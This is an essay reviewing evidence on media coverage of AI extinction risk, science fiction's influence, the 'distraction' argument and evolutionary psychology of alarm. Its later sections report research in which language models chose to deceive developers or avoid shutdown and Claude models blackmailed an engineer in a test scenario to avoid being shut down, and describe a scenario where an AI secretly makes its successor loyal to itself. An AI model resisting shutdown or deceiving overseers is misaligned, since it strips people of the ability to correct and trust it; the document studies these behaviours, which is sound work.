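For a study by Vicsek and colleagues, three trained coders read 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except when someone was criticising it.

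Coverage varied greatly with who was quoted. Among articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles with no such source. Older research is consistent with this. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 British study in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. It also cites a review of 30 studies, by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, which found that most of the research reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

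Most of this evidence covers the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people outside the field were discussing extinction. It shows that the press did not habitually predict doom, but it cannot show what happened in the spring of 2023, when coverage surged and YouGov first asked Americans about extinction. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues do include that spring, but their totals cover 34 months, so a few weeks of intense alarm would barely affect them. Neither study extends to 2025 or 2026, when concern recovered.

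### The case for an "AI panic"

The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the alarm of 2023 was real and harmful. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she describes a "mass hysteria" in which the public heard that AI would either save or kill everyone. Her examples include a June 2023 TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a headline predicting that evil robots would rise up "like the Terminator". She also cites a study of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI.

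That 13% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a headline about cheating in exams or a chatbot's mistakes isn't positive but has nothing to do with extinction. Weiss-Blatt's evidence about readers is stronger. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best-case scenarios. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", which warned that such a system could destroy the human race, was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

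Content analysts count articles, not readers, so both sides could be right. If every article mentioning existential risk drew five times as many readers as any other article about AI's harms, the 7% of articles in the 27-country study that mentioned it would have received about 28% of the reading. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, because a few famous successes are weak evidence about the typical article. But the studies may have missed some of the most prominent pieces. Allaham and colleagues could not download most of the articles they had identified, often because the publisher charged for access, as the *Financial Times* does.

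Journalists gave Weiss-Blatt two explanations for the appeal of bad news. Matthew Hutson, who writes for *The New Yorker*, said that people naturally pay more attention to threats. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that part of a reporter's job is to hold companies to account, which congratulating them on a good product does not do. By Hutson's explanation, a frightening story would attract readers whether or not it was accurate. Heath's explanation depends at least partly on the facts, because a reporter who looks for what might be wrong with a product should find more to write about when more is wrong.

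Weiss-Blatt's main complaint, however, is that when news outlets quote warnings of catastrophe, they rarely mention the two overlapping movements that many of the warnings come from, or name the wealthy donors who fund work on AI risk. The movements are the rationalists, who grew up around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, she is accusing these groups of being availability entrepreneurs. She advises reporters to say, in every story about out-of-control AI, who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Readers would also benefit from the same information about people who say that AI is safe.

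It is also easier to attract readers than to get them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for campaigners who want the public to demand stronger control of AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. One reason they suggest is that people avoid thinking about death. Their conclusion fits the polls in which many voters called extinction likely but hardly any made AI a priority.

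### The Coxon resignation as a test case

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how a warning spreads. Coxon, who was 27, announced it in a thread of seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his argument was more specific than the phrase "gambling with our lives" suggests. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

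Evan Hubinger endorsed the thread within hours. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that the catastrophe could come in the next few years.

At about six the next morning, New York time, the news site Axios published a report by VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Raw Story published a summary of it an hour and a half later, *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026). The entertainment trade press followed before noon with Welch (2026), *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. On 10 September The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reprinted Bloomberg's account as *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), which placed the resignation in a series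 of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. Coxon soon explained himself in a television interview, which accompanied CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*.

The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as an earlier resignation announcement by Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI. A view is one display on a screen, so fewer people than that saw the thread. By then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and had published a plan to keep building. Lennard recounts that within the week Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were all urging a slowdown. VandeHei and Allen had addressed their report especially to members of Congress, but politicians did not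 unite behind the warning, and President Trump dismissed it.

Parts of this episode match Kuran and Sunstein's account. It began with a striking event. Coxon set out to draw attention to a danger, which makes him what they call an availability entrepreneur, however good his motives. Many of those who passed the warning on had no way to check it. VandeHei and Allen told their readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. People in an informational cascade reason this way, and it may be sensible to do so.

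News reports also changed the message slightly. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to 2036. Axios opened its report by saying that all three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and Raw Story repeated the shorter deadline for all three. Both headlines also left out Hubinger's figure, and "could kill all humans" could describe a probability of 1% or 90%. The exclamation mark that ends Raw Story's headline came from Hubinger, who had used one himself.

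Ordinary news judgement explains much of this coverage. A named employee had left a leading company over a matter of public safety, and the person in charge of the relevant work had agreed with him on the record. Reporters would cover the same events at an aircraft manufacturer. Hubinger and Marks also had their own knowledge, unlike the typical follower in an informational cascade. Their support is extra evidence to the extent that they reached their opinions independently, but three colleagues at one company may have partly learned theirs from one another.

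The reputational cascade is the hardest part to find. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, they had been holding the warning back to keep others' approval, and his resignation made it easier to say aloud. This would resemble the sudden fall of communism, one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, when many people revealed an opinion they had long concealed. But the evidence for private fear comes mainly from Coxon and colleagues who agree with him, and staff at a company known for its concern with safety may win approval by sounding afraid.

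Dissent continued in public in September 2026, although Kuran and Sunstein also expect a strong cascade to drive it out of public discussion. Jacobin and The Intercept attacked the warnings within days, and about a quarter of Americans told pollsters that the warnings were a sales pitch.

Reporters would probably have covered the resignation in much the same way even if the danger were imaginary, because they were reporting what people had said and could not test whether it was true. The coverage therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence that Coxon, Hubinger and Marks provide, no matter how many outlets ran the story.

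### The distraction argument

Many critics object less to the accuracy of such stories than to what they displace. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It called instead for discussion of "actual risks", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The phrase assumes the disputed point, that extinction is not an actual risk, but a risk can exist now even if the harm would come later.

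Lennard made the argument again in The Intercept six days after Coxon's thread. She thinks speculating about whether the executives believe their own warnings is a waste of time. Whether or not they do, she writes, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

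To evaluate the argument, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it from articles and interviews by several critics. It has two premises.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives come to dominate the debate on AI policy, while they advocate regulating themselves;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
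   - political leaders aim their laws at possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The charge of distraction is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The argument for it is valid, so anyone who disagrees with the conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect the argument relies on, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

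Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but executives were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues attribute AI executives' influence to money and power they would have anyway.

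Swoboda and colleagues cite California. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If talk of catastrophic risks distracted politicians from present problems, we would expect the reverse.

Their reply is weakest on how companies frame the discussion. They found little evidence that companies consistently direct attention to future risks, and pointed out that OpenAI had allegedly used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. Since then, the heads of three AI companies have publicly urged a slowdown within a single week, saying their products might become too powerful. Lennard therefore has better evidence that companies direct attention to future risks than the critics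 had in 2023. That evidence doesn't show that independent researchers prompted the executives to speak by talking about extinction, or that anyone stopped attending to present harms as a result.

The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so attention to one danger reduces attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues answer that worry about extinction may lead people to look at AI's other dangers, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator that spends its budget on removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe. They still conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They are not neutral, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but readers can check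 their examples.

The distraction argument is about the harm done by talking about extinction, so even if it is sound, it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small. Similarly, a hospital that moves nurses to prepare for an epidemic leaves other patients waiting, whether or not the epidemic arrives. To decide whether talking about extinction is worth the harm, one needs to know how likely extinction is.

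### Do doom headlines crowd out other worries?

Experiments can test part of the second premise. If talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers, people who have just read about it should care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

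Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

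Participants then judged existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, they rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of the doom headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

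| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of doom headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
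| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In a controlled experiment, alarming headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. ChatGPT wrote the headlines for the experiment, so the effect did not depend on any new evidence of danger. Many critics say that alarming news makes people more afraid, and the experiment showed that it does, at least slightly and for a short time.

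Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Perhaps job losses seem less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. But the result was just short of statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. That experiment estimated a rise of 0.11 points, and its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with them. In the first experiment, doom headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

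Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. In a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

The word "automatically" is well chosen, because the experiments were very different from the conditions that worry Lennard. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. Someone who reads such headlines every day for a year might react differently, either by growing numb to them or by coming to think of AI mainly as a threat to survival. The main test also relied on ratings, so participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas newspapers and legislatures have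 to choose among dangers because front-page space and debating time are limited.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a new worry makes individuals drop an old one, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

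Lennard's claim about September 2026 is mostly of this institutional kind. To test it, researchers would have to track budgets, bills and enforcement before and after the executives' warnings. They could begin with data centres, where local opposition was already growing. If the warnings distracted people from the harms of data centres, that opposition should have stalled or fallen over the following months, and fallen most among people who heard the warnings.

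## The Terminator and other stories about machines

Films showed machines turning on their makers decades before newspapers quoted AI researchers who thought it might happen. Some critics believe people expect AI to destroy humanity because films had already given them the story. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Spiegel (2024) thinks people overestimate the danger that an armed, self-directed AI will wipe out the human race. She also thinks popular science fiction is partly why people credit machines with feelings and consciousness.

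The claim about films combines three ideas. Fiction may supply the images people associate with AI, it may raise the probability they give to a catastrophe, and it may have shaped the arguments of the experts who issue warnings. Each idea needs separate evidence. For example, someone can picture a metal skeleton with red eyes when they hear about AI and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

### The images people use

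Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), excluding anyone who studied science or engineering or worked in IT. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024–25. The students described a very bad future with AI and robots, a very good one, and the one they expected.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third used a film as shorthand. One student, asked about a bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!" Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it. The students found good futures much harder to describe, and many mentioned only better healthcare and robots that do the dishes.

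Yet most of the students did not believe the films. They typically thought science fiction contains some truth but exaggerates it enormously, and only two thought it highly realistic. Students who thought the worst scenarios could happen usually placed them 100 to 200 years away.

A British survey suggests that people think of films less often when they aren't asked for the worst case. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction, including two who named *The Terminator*. The respondents' idea of robots may have come from films, but the survey can't show that.

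Cave and colleagues then presented eight statements about what AI might do. The one they labelled "uprising" was only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us, which could happen without a revolt. Of the respondents, 44% had heard it before, 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. Far more were concerned about it (45%) than excited (7%). Slightly more people (51%) were concerned about relying too much on machines that replace people, and about coming to prefer AI's company to other people's.

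Newspapers do not always reinforce the image of AI as a robot either. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* analysed 818 pictures that six German print outlets used to illustrate articles about AI in 2019 and 2022–23. Human figures were more prominent than robots.

### Why a good story is a poor forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is nearly certain if AI development continues, has complained about these films for years. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he writes that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply is a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. This fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from events that a writer invented. People who commit it know the film is fiction, but they treat its plot as a historical case. For example, they point out that building a very smart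 AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, though that happened because the screenwriters needed a war for the story.

Stories also contain far more detail than anyone could forecast. To show this, Yudkowsky writes a mock adventure in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and each such choice makes the scene more vivid but less probable. Anyone who finds the detailed scene more likely than a vaguer one commits the conjunction fallacy, as YouGov suspected its respondents of doing in 2023.

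A short calculation shows how quickly the details add up. The numbers are invented, and each assumes that the events before it have happened.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI escapes human control this century | 10% |
| It starts a nuclear war | 20% |
| It builds humanlike robots to hunt the survivors | 10% |
| The survivors organise and fight a long war | 50% |
| The survivors win | 50% |

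The probability of the whole plot is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The first event alone has a probability of 10%, so a viewer who finds the film believable and gives the whole plot a 10% chance overestimates it by a factor of 200. But proving the plot impossible would barely lower the estimated danger, because the chance of losing control in some other way would still be 9.95%.

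In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related problem, which he called good-story bias. He reasoned that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect to overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Heroes repelling an army of robots make a better film than humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, even if the extinction is much more probable.

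Bostrom thinks correcting for this bias would shift probability from dramatic disasters to dull ones and might raise the overall estimate of extinction risk, whereas critics might expect the bias to explain why people are too afraid of AI. Films may give people the false impression that somebody would survive to fight back. But his argument starts from a supposition, and experiments are needed to test whether films change what people think is likely.

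### Experiments on killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explained in Good Authority. They varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the questions about the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half got it afterwards.

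Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that the label made no difference, and she concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are scary. In the later study, however, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. This held only for the most devoted viewers. The films may have made them wary, or they may have been drawn to such films because they were already wary.

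A larger experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Respondents saw one of four options at random: a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the AI that commands the Terminators) and the film villain Ultron; friendly household robots; the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri; or no picture. They also read, at random, that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. They then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

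The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they mattered a little in combination with the text. Average support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read the hopeful statement. The warning did not significantly lower support compared with no text.

This is weak evidence about AI doomism. Neither experiment asked how likely people thought a catastrophe was, and someone can oppose a weapon or a research programme for many other reasons. Both experiments also tested only the effect of reminding people of films. Nearly every American adult already knows about murderous robots, so researchers can't easily find an unexposed group for comparison. A reminder might have no effect on adults even if seeing such films throughout childhood had greatly influenced them.

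Fiction can change political attitudes on subjects other than AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It (2018)* reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, though many had assumed they would. News may influence fear of AI more than films, since Hoes and Gilardi's doom headlines had at least a small effect. Readers take a headline as a report about the world but know a film is made up.

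The age pattern in the polls doesn't fit a simple explanation based on *The Terminator* either. In April 2023, adults under 30 were more worried than older adults, although they were born years after the film came out. They may, however, have watched more of its successors.

### Stories and arguments since Samuel Butler

If experts got their arguments from films, the films should have come first. For the most famous films, the order is the reverse.

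| Date | Story | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a society destroys its machines for fear that they will evolve and take over | |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers called robots revolt and kill almost everyone | |
| 1951 | | Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, tells an audience to expect machines to take control eventually |
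| 1960 | | Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied automatic control, warns that a machine may pursue a purpose its makers did not really want |
| 1965 | | I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, argues that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills members of a spaceship's crew | |
| 1984 | *The Terminator* | |

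By 1965, Turing, Wiener and Good had stated early versions of several premises of the modern risk argument. The argument therefore cannot have come from *2001* or *The Terminator*, although both may have helped it spread.

Historical evidence supports the idea that older fiction shaped experts' thinking about machines. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. Wiener illustrated his warning with tales of magic that grants exactly what people ask for, including Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to keep machines under control, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so the influence ran in both directions.

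But whether a story came before an argument or influenced it doesn't show whether the argument is sound, and rejecting an argument because it came from a novel would be the genetic fallacy. A better test is whether the argument still works without the story. Good's argument can be stated and disputed without one: if a machine can outdo people at all intellectual work, and designing machines is intellectual work, then it can outdo people at designing machines.

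Today's experts also argue mostly about premises of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. When optimists and pessimists disagreed, they usually differed over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risk is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled in the long run, differ on how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The study did not examine how the guests came to their beliefs, so a film seen in childhood could still make one forecast feel more natural than another.

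Risk researchers also write stories. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, follows an AI system called Agent-4 as it secretly tries to make its successor loyal to itself. Writing a concrete story can expose gaps that are easy to miss in an abstract argument. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, though, each named system and dated event makes the scenario less likely to come true as written, and finding it gripping is not evidence that it will.

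### How the film differs from the risk argument

People who worry about AI often disown *The Terminator*, because its plot differs from their argument at several points.

| | The *Terminator* films | The risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet treats humans as enemies to exterminate | The system has some other goal, and people are in its way |
| Awareness | Skynet becomes self-aware and turns on its makers | The system needs ability and the wrong goal, whether or not it is conscious |
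| Means | Humanlike robots hunt people with guns | Software can act through computer networks, existing machines and people it deceives or pays |
| Conflict | Survivors fight a long war and eventually win | A superintelligence foresees resistance, so people never get a war they could win |

Yudkowsky objects most to how *The Terminator* affects conversations about AI. The film suggests a struggle between "us" and "them", so people ask who would win instead of asking what other kinds of mind an AI might have, or how its behaviour depends on the way people build it. Anyone who wants to discuss those questions must first explain why there will be no marching robots. And since AI systems don't hate anyone, a listener who thinks the danger depends on hatred will conclude that there is no danger.

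The film and the argument are closer than this suggests. Skynet is software, and the robots are its tools. In the 1991 sequel, it attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which closely resembles the argument's fourth premise, that a system will resist correction. A critic could fairly say that researchers kept part of the plot and removed the robots. That would count against the premise if the film were the only reason to believe it, but researchers offer a different reason, that a system can't achieve most goals once someone has turned it off.

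Science fiction can also make people less worried about AI. A few of the Budapest students reacted against its gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like science fiction, and that disasters feel less urgent when they are placed a century or two away. They did not measure how often this happens, so their interviews cannot show whether films create more fear than they remove. ChatGPT's fluency made the films seem more realistic to some students, while others learned from using it how much the films exaggerate.

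Saying "That's just *The Terminator*" doesn't refute a warning about AI, just as the film itself doesn't support one. Screenwriters choose their plots for drama, and a dramatic event can still happen. If people would dismiss a warning that sounds like a film whether or not it was true, the film is keeping them calm regardless of the actual danger.

### Stories that machines learn from

AI developers have recently found another reason to care about these stories, because a language model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining, and is then trained further to behave as a helpful assistant. The pretraining text includes many stories about machines that lie, scheme and kill.

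In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several fairly small models from scratch on different text. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1% of the total. In one model's documents, AI systems behaved badly in difficult situations, and in the other's they behaved well. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a safe action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some questions matched situations in the artificial documents, and others did not.

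| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI clearly affected these models. Removing it from the training data made them choose the misaligned action less often, and adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but the increase did not extend to other situations, and after the later stage of training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. However, bad documents that the researchers added only near the end of pretraining did have a lasting effect.

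The experiment did not test the effect of fiction separately. The text that Tice and colleagues removed included news and research about AI, and their artificial documents ranged from research papers to film plots. So warnings by safety researchers could have the same effect as a film about a murderous computer. The models were also far weaker than today's best, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

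Anthropic suspects that science fiction in particular influenced how its Claude models behaved. In earlier tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it "most likely" learned from science fiction. In support of this, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it were playing someone else. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who later endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning, were among the paper's co-authors.

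When the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This does not prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas also almost eliminated the misbehaviour, and those conversations were not stories about AI. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which covers much more than fiction.

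If stories about rogue machines do make AI systems trained on them slightly more dangerous, that complicates the attempt to debunk fear of AI by pointing to films, because the same stories would have both frightened people and added to the danger. The connection gives little support to doomism, because viewers frightened by The Terminator in 1984 knew nothing about training data. Developers can also counteract the stories fairly easily. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a small share of text about well-behaved machines helped far more than a similar amount about rogue ones hurt.

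## Intuition, temperament and belief in the end of the world

Nearly every American adult has come across stories about machines that kill people, but fewer than half say they are concerned that AI will end the human race. Some critics trace the fear to an inherited human tendency to be quick to suspect danger. Psychologists have also studied whether an anxious temperament, religious faith or an existing belief that the world will soon end helps explain why some people worry more than others.

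### Patterns and agents

Within a few days in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, several large banks and the US National Security Agency's classified network, and a communications failure grounded flights across the country. Some people suspected a single hidden cause, such as terrorists, a hostile state or AI out of control. In *AI Apocalypse Redux*, Shermer (2026) points to separate, ordinary causes, including a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network overload during a router upgrade. He then asks why people were so eager to connect the events.

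Michael Shermer, who publishes *Skeptic* magazine, answers with two tendencies he named years earlier, patternicity and agenticity. His Scientific American article *Patternicity* defines the first as the tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless noise, such as a face in the rocks of Mars. *Why People Believe Invisible Agents Control the World*, also in Scientific American, describes the second as the tendency to believe that invisible beings with intentions are in control. Patternicity would lead someone to link the outages, and agenticity would lead them to look for a culprit.

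Agenticity could also make the risk argument seem stronger than it is, because the argument's first two premises attribute goals to AI systems. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* adds that frightened people need less evidence to perceive a threat. Someone already alarmed about AI might therefore see intentions in a chatbot where a calmer person would see a program following its training.

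But AI systems differ from the face on Mars because engineers deliberately build them to carry out tasks. Researchers can test whether a system would resist being switched off, as Anthropic did when it placed its models in an invented blackmail scenario. A person who relies on such tests has evidence besides intuition.

### When false alarms are the better policy

Shermer explains both tendencies by the unequal harm of two kinds of error. An early human ancestor hears a rustle in the grass, which could be the wind or a predator. Running from the wind (a false positive) wastes a little energy, but ignoring a predator (a false negative) could kill her. Ancestors who were quick to run were therefore more likely to survive and pass on that tendency.

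The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modelled this in 2008, starting from the rule that an animal should act on a suspected pattern when *pb* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the pattern is real, *b* is the benefit of acting if it is, and *c* is the loss from acting. If fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and an attack would take 1,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000.

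Suppose predators cause 5 of every 1,000 rustles. One animal flees from every rustle, a second never flees, and a third flees only from loud rustles. The third escapes four of the five predators but also runs from 100 harmless noises.

| Policy | Correct judgements | Cost of fleeing | Cost of attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flee | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee from loud rustles | 899 | 104 | 1,000 | 1,104 |
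| Never flee | 995 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The animal that always flees does best even though it is wrong 99.5% of the time, while the animal that never flees does worst.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain and fever. People put up with a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast because they want one that never misses a fire. Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, at first could not believe his own calculations, which showed that false alarms will vastly outnumber responses to real danger when a defence imposes little burden. He calls this "normal and optimal" in his *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*.

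Most people learn about AI from other people, not from their own senses, and the same reasoning about which mistake is worse may apply there too. Wrongly ignoring a warning about a poisonous plant can be fatal, while wrongly ignoring a tip about an edible one means missing a meal. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* argues that people therefore tend to believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. If so, people are more likely to believe a prediction that AI will kill everyone than an equally well-supported prediction that it will cure all diseases.

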